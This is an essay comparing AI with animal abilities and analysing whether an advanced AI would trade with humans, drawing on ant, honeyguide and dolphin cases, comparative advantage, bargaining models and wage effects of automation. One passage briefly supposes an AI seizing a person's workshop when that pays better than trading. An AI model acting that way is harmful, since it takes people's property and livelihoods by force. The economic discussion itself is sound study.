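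The language models of 2024 are too old to show what current ones would do, especially since newer models have learned to explore the games in ARC-AGI-3. Tracking hidden objects may still be a weakness, as it was the lowest-scoring ability that Prunty and colleagues measured in 2026. The larger problem is that the models were compared with children rather than animals. An AI that does worse than a six-year-old might still beat a pigeon, and three of the ten levels were hard for the children too. To compare AI systems with animals, researchers would have to build the same arenas out of wood and test real pigeons in them.

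Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022; revised journal version 2023). It extends Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's, to how machines and animals interact with the physical world. The task depends on the animal, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

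Later work has mostly narrowed the proposal to something researchers can attempt. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which virtual animals pass if they are indistinguishable from living ones in a virtual environment. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) concentrates on learning. Experimenters control everything a chick sees from hatching, give a machine the same experience, and check whether both learn to recognise the same objects. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a project to connect a model of the fruit fly's nervous system, based on complete wiring diagrams, to a simulated body. None of these projects has produced a machine that passes for a whole animal.

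Testing whether a machine resembles an animal is an imperfect way to measure its ability. A machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail such a test, because an observer could easily tell it from a beaver. The chick experiment avoids this problem by measuring what a machine can learn from a fixed amount of experience, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### Dogs and electronic noses

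Smell is the animal ability that people most often rely on animals for, and researchers have measured it fairly well. They report sensitivity, the share of real targets that a dog or device detects, and specificity, the share of non-targets that it correctly ignores.

*Exploring ideal scent detection dog characteristics for successful professional deployment* gives typical results for dogs. After only two days of training, dogs detected black tea with a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 97.4%. Police dogs searching for hidden drugs needed 64 seconds. They were right in 87.7% of trials, gave a false alert in 5.3%, and found nothing within ten minutes in the remaining 7.0%. In one study cited in *Synthetic Cadaver Odorants and the Sulfur Gap*, dogs detected traces of human remains with a sensitivity of 75% to 100% and a specificity of 91% to 100%.

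Medical results vary far more. According to *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer*, six dogs in a 2004 experiment correctly picked out the urine of bladder cancer patients 41% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. In 2015, two German Shepherds detected prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 98.2%. Accuracy in detecting the coronavirus varied widely between dogs. *At what cycle threshold level are dogs able to detect SARS-CoV-2* tested 11 trained dogs on sweat samples. The best had a sensitivity of 87%, but five were not clearly better than chance. *Dogs’ Detection of Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 by Non-Working Dogs* tested non-working dogs, whose average sensitivity was 71.4% on samples of the Delta variant, and whose specificity was only 50.7%.

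An electronic nose is a set of gas sensors connected to software that learns to recognise patterns in their readings. *Innovative Approaches to Early Detection of Cancer* cites a review of 52 studies in which the devices' sensitivity for cancer ranged from 48.3% to 95.8% and their specificity from 10% to 100%. These extremes don't show how a typical device performs, but they do show that results from one device don't reliably predict results from another. *Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, rates dogs as more reliable than electronic sensors at detecting the smell of tumours. However, few of these figures come from testing a dog and a device on the same samples, so it is uncertain how much more reliable dogs are.

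Small differences in specificity matter a great deal when targets are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 suitcases contain drugs. A dog as accurate as those in the tea experiment would find about nine of them and give about 260 false alerts. A device with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 90% would give about 1,000 false alerts, so inspectors would have to open nearly four times as many suitcases to find the same number with drugs.

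The dogs' advantage probably comes more from their noses than their brains. A dog has roughly 800 kinds of smell receptor, while an electronic nose usually has between a few sensors and a few dozen. AI already recognises patterns in data well, but no software can recover a difference that the sensors did not register. Still, learning a new smell in two days is impressive, and medical devices need many samples from patients because diet, age and surroundings also alter a person's smell.

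*Termite Detection Techniques in Embankment Maintenance* compares electronic noses with dogs for finding termites in earth banks. Electronic noses are easy to automate but sensitive to heat and humidity. Dogs tire, and a handler has to interpret their behaviour. For continuous monitoring at a fixed location, an electronic nose may be the better choice even if a dog is much better at detecting scents.

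### Flying and finding the way home

A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram and burns roughly 10 milligrams of sugar an hour in flight. This supplies about 170 joules an hour, or a little under 50 milliwatts. A good lithium battery stores about 0.9 joules per milligram, compared with 17 for sugar, so a battery with the same energy as an hour's sugar would weigh nearly twice as much as the bee. Electric motors can waste less energy than muscles do, which would reduce this weight difference but probably not remove it.

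Engineers have made flying robots of nearly this size that rely on outside support. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) describes one that carries its own sensors and computer but not yet a battery. Batteries and the electronics to manage them would add 1 to 1.5 grams, the weight of ten or more bees, and make the robot 15% to 35% larger. The actuators that flap its wings use 94% of its power and the flight electronics use 6%, so better software or a more efficient chip would save very little power.

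The sensors have shrunk faster. Those in *TinySense* (2025) weigh 78.4 milligrams with their electronics, less than a bee, and use 15 milliwatts, though a bee's whole brain weighs only about 1 milligram. Robots that fly with a battery on board are much bigger. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) presents its robot as the lightest of its kind to achieve sustained free flight. Its wings span about 60 centimetres, several times those of the butterfly it imitates, partly because its motors, circuit board and battery could not be scaled down in proportion.

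Insects also navigate with very little equipment. A desert ant works out its direction from the sun and polarised light in the sky, and its distance partly by counting its steps. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to ants' legs after the ants had walked to food. The ants took about as many steps home as they had taken on the way out, but the stilts made each step longer, so they walked well past the nest.

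A machine can easily do that calculation. Aircraft and submarines have kept track of their position in this way for decades, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where there are no navigation satellites. Machines can't yet combine navigation, flight and hours of foraging in a body of 100 milligrams. The insect's lead depends on limits to weight and energy, and would disappear if the task allowed a larger drone.

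### What an advanced AI could fix

One way to separate a cognitive gap from a bodily one is to test different controllers on the same body. *HomeLoop* (2026) compared controllers on a simulated household robot. A hand-written program completed 174 tasks across ten additional homes, while Google's Gemma model completed 73 of them (42.0%). Gemma's results in the original home would have predicted 105. In seven of eight homes, Gemma turned off the stove while a resident was cooking. The hand-written program may have had information that Gemma had to discover, but the robot's body was clearly capable of completing the tasks.

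Much of the difficulty with housework is therefore cognitive. A researcher at Sunday Robotics, interviewed in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, thinks memory is a bigger obstacle than movement, because a robot carrying a plate has to remember where the dishwasher is when the camera can no longer see it. The difficulty of handling keys and plugs is both cognitive and physical. Better programs produced the gains in simulated screw-fastening, but real robot hands also have a much poorer sense of touch than human hands. The gap in smell and insect-sized flight is mostly physical, and a better controller for today's hardware would close little of it.

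An advanced AI might close the bodily gaps by designing better hardware. Dogs and bees show that sensitive noses and tiny flying bodies are physically possible, and the AI wouldn't have to copy them, just as aircraft designers didn't have to copy feathers. But people have worked on electronic noses since the early 1980s, and customs officers still use dogs. An AI that only equalled human engineers would start with the same unsolved problems. To do better, it would have to be more inventive or much faster, and even with faster research, physical testing would still take time, as with household robots.

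How soon an AI finished developing an artificial nose would also depend on demand for the device. Dogs work for food and play, so even an AI capable of designing the device might find it cheaper to use a dog.

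## Gains from trade between unequal parties

An AI that used dogs to search luggage would benefit from the skill of an animal that it outclassed at most other things. People could one day be in the dogs' position, worse than AI systems at most tasks but still useful for a few. Some people therefore hope that an advanced AI would trade with humans rather than harm them, but a common reply is "We don't trade with ants."

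### The ant argument

The reply is an argument by analogy, and it has several premises:

1. Humans are far more powerful and intelligent than ants.
2. Ants have nothing to offer, because people can do anything that ants can do, and do it better.
3. If ants did have something valuable, people could just take it.
4. This is why people don't trade with ants.
5. An advanced AI would stand to people as people stand to ants.

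If all five premises are true, an advanced AI would have no reason to trade with people. Katja Grace (2023) accepts the first and disputes the others.

She counters the second by listing work that ants could do and people would plausibly pay for. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to a crack inside a wall, or check a building for smoke. Many of these jobs are hard for people, who don't fit into pipes and walls.

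Grace also estimates what it would cost to employ a million ants for a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they are paid in sugar. Ants that gather food usually bring home more than they eat, so an employer might have to pay them more than that, and she guesses $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour, so $5 would pay for less than nine minutes of work.

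To judge what the ants could do for this money, Grace considers a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram animal carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She thinks this is more than the weight of crumbs dropped in a small cafeteria. The figures are rough and not quite consistent. At 2 milligrams each, 70 grams would feed only 35,000 ants, so the colony was probably much smaller than a million or had other food as well. A million ants could presumably carry more, which makes her estimate cautious, but it omits the cost to the cafeteria of having that many ants inside.

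The third premise is plausible for goods but not for most services. A thief can take a baker's bread, but not the bread that the baker would have made tomorrow. If people attacked an ant colony, they would get some dirt and a little food, but the ants wouldn't clean the pipes. Grace thinks people overlook this because they imagine trade as swapping objects of fixed value, in which case a strong party can always do better by stealing. Trade in services creates value that wouldn't otherwise exist. People have often forced others to work, but that also requires communication, and an ant wouldn't understand a threat of punishment.

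### Whether communication is the obstacle

Grace's own explanation for the fourth premise is that people can't communicate with ants, so they can't tell ants what they want done or offer to pay for it. She allows that the problem may go beyond language, since ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago.

Trade could start with a very simple message. If people could tell the ants in a house that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. She also uses this point to answer the idea that an advanced AI would find human concepts too crude for conversation, since two parties can make a useful deal without sharing all of the cleverer one's concepts. In her view, people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. AI systems already communicate with people, so the comparison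 in the fifth premise fails on that point.

One objection is that ants are physically able to do most of the jobs on Grace's list but lack the mental ability, so being able to talk to them would not be enough. An ant that received instructions for mending a pipe would still have to understand them and coordinate the work with thousands of others. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about the year 400, but this works only because ants attack other insects anyway.

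The objection is fair, since ants lack more than the word "communication" usually covers. But it does little to support the analogy. People can understand instructions, plan a job and remember what they agreed to, so they have whichever of these abilities ants lack.

### Grace's concession

Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to people if ants could talk. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI might at some point do everything that people can.

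She asks whether a human-level AI would also be "ant level", and suggests that it might want to trade with ants for longer than with people. The suggestion has some merit, since an AI could match human engineers and still have no machine as small and capable as an insect.

A defender of the ant argument could say that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, so ants still show how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly agrees, but she thinks a creature that can't communicate is more useless than one that merely lacks skills, since even an unskilled creature can agree to get out of the way. Such an agreement may not be worth much, because a householder wouldn't pay ants more to leave than it would cost to poison them.

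Her better argument is that an AI could become very powerful before it can do everything people do. If AI capability profiles stay uneven, an AI could be much more powerful than people and still have several uses for them.

### Honeyguides

If Grace is right about communication, people should sometimes trade with animals that can signal to them, even much less intelligent ones. The greater honeyguide, a small brown African bird, is the best-studied example. It eats beeswax and knows where wild bees nest, but it can't safely get at the wax. Honey hunters can drive the bees off with smoke and chop the nest open. The bird gives a chattering call and flies from tree to tree until it reaches a nest, where the hunters take the honey and the bird eats the leftover wax. University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) notes that nobody trains or coerces the birds. A Portuguese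 missionary described the practice in what is now Mozambique in 1588.

Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the hunters' call makes a difference. Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt. On each search walk, the researchers played a recording of this call, ordinary human words or the call of a dove. *Honeyguides and humans* (2016), a blog account of the study, reports the results of 24 walks with each sound. A honeyguide offered to guide on 66.7% of the walks with the hunters' call, 25% of those with human words and 33.3% of those with the dove. The searchers found a nest on 54.2% of walks with the hunters' call and 16.7% with each of the other sounds.

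The birds' information was good. Hunters found a nest after 75.3% of guiding events. The average direction in which the birds set off was within 1.7 degrees of the nest's direction, but errors to the left and right cancel out in this average. The average's confidence interval suggests that a typical flight began 25 to 30 degrees off.

In Tanzania, Hadza hunters attract the same species with a whistle. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played both peoples' signals in both places, on 77 walks of 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 walks of 30 minutes in Tanzania. The table shows how often a bird offered to guide.

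| Sound | Tanzania (Hadza area) | Mozambique (Yao area) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| A hunter calling his own name | 26.1% | 50% |

In each place, the birds responded most to the local signal. The sounds faded with distance at about the same rate in both landscapes, so the birds weren't simply hearing the local one better. Spottiswoode and Wood conclude that honeyguides learn the signals of the people around them, though the urge to guide seems to be innate.

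This is about as direct a test of Grace's claim as is possible in the wild. In each area, the birds knew where to find nests, the people knew how to open them, and the gap in power between them was the same whichever recording was playing. Only the signal changed, and in Tanzania the right signal more than tripled the birds' willingness to cooperate.

In earlier fieldwork, Hadza hunters found 3.3 bees' nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. From these figures, Spottiswoode and Wood calculate that a hunter in the area who whistled would find about 2.8 nests an hour, while one who used the Yao call would find 1.2.

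Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters often hid, buried or burned the leftover comb so that the honeyguide would stay hungry and guide them again. *To Bees or Not to Bees*, a 2025 study from Mozambique, confirms that honeyguides sometimes lead people to other animals instead of bees, but concludes that this is probably not punishment for failing to reward the bird, as one traditional explanation holds. A honeyguide may guide less after bad experiences with people, but it doesn't seem to have any stronger way to secure its share.

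### Fishing with dolphins

In Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers have worked with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. The fishers stand at the edge of a canal and throw nets for mullet, a migratory fish they can't see in the murky water. The dolphins herd the mullet towards the fishers, and then a dolphin dives suddenly or slaps the water with its head or tail. The fishers treat this as the signal to throw.

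*Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism* (Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge, 2023) reports 267 hours of observations of fishers and dolphins over 44 days, made with drones, underwater sonar and microphones, and GPS wristbands on the fishers. When dolphins were present, the odds of catching any mullet were 17 times as high (confidence interval from under 4 to over 300), and fishers caught nearly four times as many fish. Fishers cast their nets promptly and close to a signalling dolphin in 45.8% of the interactions, and these interactions produced 86% of the 4,955 mullet they caught.

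Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, tested whether fishers catch more with dolphins simply because dolphins come when fish are plentiful. They counted the mullet on sonar images from 14 days in 2018. Fishers caught 1,658 mullet in 280 coordinated events (5.9 per event) and 263 in 220 uncoordinated ones (1.2 per event). Part of the difference probably arose because more fishers were in the water when dolphins were around. In a statistical model that included fish abundance, the effect of coordination on the catch was 2.44 times as strong as that of abundance. The two studies share a site and several researchers, so the second is a useful check on the first but not an independent replication.

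The dolphins' gain is harder to measure because nobody has counted the fish they catch. In interviews, 61% of experienced fishers said they could feel dolphins pulling a mullet or two from their nets. Cantor and colleagues also found that dolphins that fished with people had about 13% higher survival than those that didn't. This may be largely because they spent less time near illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon, which catch and kill dolphins. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a 2025 review, warns that the exchange may become one-sided, or turn into theft, when fish are scarce or the partners coordinate badly.

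### What the animal cases can support

Honeyguides and dolphins exchange services with people using only one or two signals, despite a large gap in intelligence. But researchers can only study the partnerships that formed. Many other animals don't trade with people even though people understand their signals, such as a growl, because communication makes trade possible but not necessarily worthwhile.

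Like people, honey badgers break into bees' nests, and people have long told stories of honeyguides leading them there. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* finds no conclusive evidence that this happens. If it doesn't, one reason may be that badgers don't call the birds or follow them as people do. But people are also unusually good at opening nests, and that may be the reason instead.

The two partnerships also avoid most of what makes trade difficult. The animal does what it would do anyway to find food, and each side gets its reward within minutes, so neither has to trust the other for long. Macaques at a temple in Bali go further, stealing tourists' glasses and phones and returning them for food. Older macaques prefer to steal the items people will trade the most for. But no wild animal works for a month in return for a reward at the end. A person could make that kind of deal with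 an AI, but would need some reason to expect the reward.

People also abandon such partnerships when they no longer need them. Spottiswoode and Wood list beekeeping and cheap sugar among the threats to honey-hunting with birds. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* and found that the practice survives there mainly as a pastime among boys who herd cattle. The birds there can presumably find nests as well as ever.

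### Comparative advantage

Honeyguides have something to offer people because they are better at finding nests. Grace's concession is about a harder case, in which the stronger party is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that trade can still benefit both sides. In his example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make either wine or cloth, but both countries gain if Portugal makes the wine and England makes the cloth.

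The reason is opportunity cost, which is how much of one product a party gives up to make one unit of another. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost is lower than the other party's, even if the other party is better at the task.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 1 repair. For each of them, a repair takes as long as a report, so making one repair means giving up one report. The AI would therefore trade at most one report for a repair, and the person would accept no less than one, so neither can gain from trading.

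Now suppose that in an hour the AI can still write 100 reports but can make only 2 repairs. It gives up 50 reports for each repair it makes, while the person still gives up only one. Both are better off if the AI gives the person more than 1 but fewer than 50 reports for each repair.

Suppose the AI and the person each work for an hour, and the AI needs one repair. Without trade, the AI spends half an hour on the repair and writes 50 reports in the other half, while the person writes 1 report. Together they produce 51 reports and a repair. If the person does the repair instead, the AI can write reports for the whole hour, and together they produce 100 reports and a repair. Trade adds 49 reports, and the price of the repair determines who gets them.

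| Price of the repair | AI's gain | Person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 reports | 48 reports | 1 report |
| 10 reports | 40 reports | 9 reports |
| 49 reports | 1 report | 48 reports |

The AI dominates the person in both examples because it is better at both reports and repairs, but its profile has a different shape in each. The first AI is 100 times as productive as the person at both tasks, while the second is 100 times as productive at reports and twice as productive at repairs. If engineers made the second AI 100 times faster at everything, it could produce 10,000 reports or 200 repairs in an hour. It would still give up 50 reports to do one repair, and hiring the person for that repair would still yield 49 extra reports. If engineers instead improved only its repairs, from 2 an hour to 100, this gain would disappear.

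So the gains from trade come from differences between the parties' profiles, not from the size of the lead. The two sides can trade without settling which is more capable overall, which would require weighing reports against repairs. They only need to compare how many reports each gives up per repair.

Opportunity costs are almost never exactly equal, so in theory trade nearly always offers some gain, but the gain may be very small. If the AI could make 90 repairs an hour instead of 2, it would give up about 1.11 reports for each repair, and hiring the person would create only 0.11 of a report.

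### Why a large lead can still prevent trade

The size of the AI's lead matters again when the trade itself takes effort. The AI that makes 2 repairs an hour spends 30 minutes on each. If it gives the person 10 reports in exchange for a repair, and writing all 10 takes it 6 minutes, it saves 24 minutes. It should make the trade as long as explaining the job and checking the result take less than 24 minutes of its time.

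The faster AI needs only 18 seconds for a repair and 3.6 seconds to write the 10 reports, so trading the reports for a repair saves it 14.4 seconds. It could perhaps write the instructions in that time and do other work while the person read them. But if the person asked a few questions or made a mistake that the AI had to fix, the saving would be gone. An AI could therefore stop trading with people because it had become faster, even if the shape of its profile never changed.

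Better communication has the opposite effect because it makes deals easier to reach. The case for trade based on comparative advantage depends most on this part of Grace's argument. Explaining a job to ants is effectively impossible, so no difference in opportunity costs is large enough to make trade with them worthwhile.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Ricardo's result depends on several assumptions. Both sides must want what the other can make, so an AI with nothing to repair won't pay for repairs. In the example, the AI also has a fixed number of hours. If it could cheaply run a second copy of itself to do repairs, it would not have to give up 50 reports for each repair. Each side must also control its own time and property and be free to refuse a trade.

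Even when all this holds, the theorem doesn't determine the exchange rate. In the example, the person might get 2 reports for a repair or 49, and both rates are consistent with the theorem.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. At 10 reports a repair, a person earns 80 reports in an eight-hour day, compared with the 8 they could produce alone. If food and rent cost 100 reports a day, they still can't live on what they earn. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

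The theorem shows only that, once the AI exists, the person does better by trading with it than by not trading. It doesn't show that the person is better off than before the AI existed, since the AI's arrival could make other things more expensive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who generally expects people to keep their jobs, as accepting that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened.

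Finally, the theorem compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a stronger party may have other options. At 10 reports a repair, the AI gains 40 reports by hiring the person for an hour, but it would do better to take over the person's workshop if that gained it 60. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this objection, and *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade only with people who are already protected from the AI. Thompson (2025) is more hopeful and presents a model in which even a greedy superintelligence often does better by leaving people with part of what they produce.

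## What sets the price of a remaining skill

Comparative advantage allows the price of a repair to be anywhere between 1 and 50 reports. The price within that range depends on what each side would do without the other. That depends on whether the AI has another way to get repairs, whether other people offer them, and whether the AI has to leave the person alone if talks fail.

### Dividing the gain from one repair

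In the running example, the AI gives up 50 reports to make one repair, and the person gives up 1. If the AI buys a repair from the person for p reports, the AI gains 50 − p and the person gains p − 1. If they split the total gain of 49 reports evenly, the price is 25.5 reports.

John Nash proposed a general rule for such cases in 1950. It picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets without a deal. Here that product is (50 − p) × (p − 1), which is largest at a price of 25.5. Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar result in 1982 by modelling the haggling as a series of alternating offers in which both sides lose from delay. If they are equally patient and the time between offers is short, they split the gain evenly, but a less patient side gets less. If the person discounts future gains at three times the AI's rate, perhaps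 because the rent is due, the AI gets three-quarters of the gain and the price falls to 13.25.

Now suppose the AI can build a machine that makes repairs at a cost of 5 reports each. This is the replacement cost, what the AI would spend to get a repair without the person, and the AI won't pay the person more than that. Whether it pays less depends on how the machine affects the negotiation.

If the AI has to break off talks to use the machine, the machine is an outside option. In Rubinstein's model, the threat to leave matters only if leaving would be better than the deal on offer. Leaving would be better than accepting a price of 25.5, so the person has to come down to 5. The person doesn't have to go any lower, because at 5 the AI gains nothing by leaving.

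If the machine keeps making repairs while the two sides bargain, it is part of the disagreement point. A deal then saves the AI only the difference between 5 reports and the price. They are bargaining over the 4 reports between 1 and 5, and Nash's rule sets the price at 3.

| Cost of a repair by machine | Price if the machine is an outside option | Price if it is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
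| No machine | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 30 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

A machine that costs 30 reports per repair has no effect as an outside option, because the AI already pays less than that. If the machine is the disagreement point, it lowers the price by 10 reports. A company is closer to the outside-option case if it would have to build a factory first, and closer to the disagreement-point case if it already runs such machines for other work.

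In both cases, the person's pay can fall by 80% or more even if the machine never does a paid repair. A count of the jobs that machines have taken would not include this loss.

### How many people offer the skill

So far there has been one buyer and one seller. If instead the AI needs ten repairs and a hundred people can make them, anyone without work gains by undercutting a rival who charges more than 1. This competition pushes the price towards 1, with or without a machine.

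The opposite happens when repairs are scarce. If several AI companies need a thousand repairs and people can make only a hundred, the companies have to make the rest themselves, giving up 50 reports for each one. One more human repair saves 50 reports, so the companies will bid against one another until the price is close to 50. A machine that could make a repair in place of only 5 reports would bring this price down to 5 as well.

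Whether a remaining skill is scarce depends partly on which tasks automation removes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes David Autor and Neil Thompson's theory of this. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles unusual cases and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise even as employment falls. If software instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, and wages may fall while employment rises.

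*Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that optimistic forecasts assume most workers have the unwritten, high-context knowledge that complements AI. Toner's colleague who manages research grants has a lot of this knowledge, but many jobs may need much less.

### Complements and bottlenecks

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes when one can stand in for the other. Suppose an economy uses an amount A of AI work and an amount H of human work. These formulas for its output represent the two cases:

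- Complements: AH/(A + H)
- Substitutes: A + H

In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Labour's share of income is then A/(A + H) in the first case and H/(A + H) in the second. In the table, human work stays fixed at 1 while AI work grows.

| AI work (A) | Output, complements | Labour's share | Output, substitutes | Labour's share |
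|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% | 100 | 1% |

With complements, workers' income more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81, as A grows from 1 to 9. They end up with nearly all of the output, but output can never exceed 1 and has almost stopped growing. With substitutes, workers' income stays at 1, and their share falls to 10% only because the AI's income has grown.

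In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy with the first kind of formula. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". How strongly these tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1/2, their formula has the form AH/(A + H). They use 0.3, which makes weak links limit output even more.

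Automating a kind of work completely can add little to total output. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and at an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, machines that did all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti count as a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%, or by just under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

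In the long run, the split of income between workers and capital depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can never do some of them, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If machines can do them all, it rises to 100%. In the version of the model that continues past trends, growth looks the same either way for the next 75 years, so it might be hard to tell from economic statistics which outcome is coming.

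These simulations are preliminary, and critics dispute how fast automation will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. The disagreement is over how long the weak links will last, which affects how long workers could charge a high price for them.

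Computers give some support to the idea of weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating part of the job can raise the value of the rest. But he expects Uber drivers' wages to fall, because a driverless car does all their tasks.

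*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

Suppose a job has two tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The quality of each task equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, so half a day on each produces 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine then takes over the first task at a quality of 0.5, no better than the worker's. The worker now spends the whole day on the second task, and output doubles to 0.5. When the machine's quality rises to 0.9, so does output, and the firm would lose all of that output if the worker left.

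Then the machine learns the second task, also at a quality of 0.9. It can now produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 alone. The worker still does the second task better and raises output to 0.9, but the firm would now lose only 0.09 if the worker left. The most the firm would pay the worker drops by nine-tenths in one step, just after a period when better machines were making the worker more valuable. Rising pay for a bottleneck skill is therefore no evidence that the skill will keep its price.

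Wages are hard to predict before that last step. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to employing the worker improves.

A person who is better than an AI at one step of a job may still lose that step to it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, in which an AI can do several neighbouring steps in an unbroken chain. Suppose the middle step costs 2 if a person does it and 5 if the AI does it, and each handoff between them costs 2. Using the person requires two handoffs and costs 6 in total, so the firm leaves the step to the AI. The same person could keep an identical step at the end of the process, where there is only one handoff and the total is 4.

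### An economy in which AI can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages once AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In his model, computing power keeps growing but is limited at any moment, so using some of it to replace a worker leaves less for producing other things. People therefore still earn a wage, and what they can earn depends on how much computing power their work saves. Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

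Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live music may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, although the theory might seem to imply that AI should specialise in what it does relatively best and leave the rest to people. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one may produce both goods, and its own costs then set their relative price. AI comes to resemble the larger country as computing power grows while the supply of human work stays fixed. If only people made repairs, the economy would produce ever more reports but the same number of repairs, so at some point it would become profitable to use computers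 for repairs too.

In the example, the AI's cost of 50 reports per repair would become the price of every repair, including repairs done by people. In Restrepo's model, workers in bottleneck jobs get the highest price in the range and so keep the whole gain from trade. Supplementary work pays less than it would cost to automate because plenty of people can already do it, so nobody automates it.

Even so, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁷, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second. If work were worth the computing a brain does, labour's share would be half when the world's computers reached the same total, and 1% when they reached about 100 times as much. This is only a rough guide, because the computing a task needs may have little to do with what a brain uses.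 For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less computing than a brain.

Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading their paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, as a formal version of the argument that it can be worth trading with ants. On that reading, it answers part of the question Grace left open. An AI that can do everything people can would still have a reason to hire them, as long as it had better uses for its computers.

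How much a remaining skill would pay depends on how little computing the work eventually needs. An article on Econlib, an economics website, argues that computing will stay scarce because chips are approaching physical limits. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, while the article calculates that transistors can become only about 140 times denser. But that figure compares widths, and shrinking a transistor 140-fold in both length and width would fit nearly 20,000 times as many in the same area. Better programs can also reduce the computing a task needs without any change in the chips. The article's stronger argument is that cheaper computing creates new uses, which could keep computing scarce.

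### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

A person who makes eight repairs a day and needs 100 reports a day for food and rent has to earn at least 12.5 reports per repair.

| Situation | Price of a repair | Income per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies need more repairs than people can make | 50 | 400 |
| One AI and one person split the gain evenly | 25.5 | 204 |
| A machine at a cost of 5 is the outside option | 5 | 40 |
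| The same machine is the disagreement point | 3 | 24 |
| Many people compete for little work | 1 | 8 |

The person has the same skill in all five rows, and the AI always gives up 50 reports if it makes a repair itself, but the person earns enough to live on only in the first two rows.

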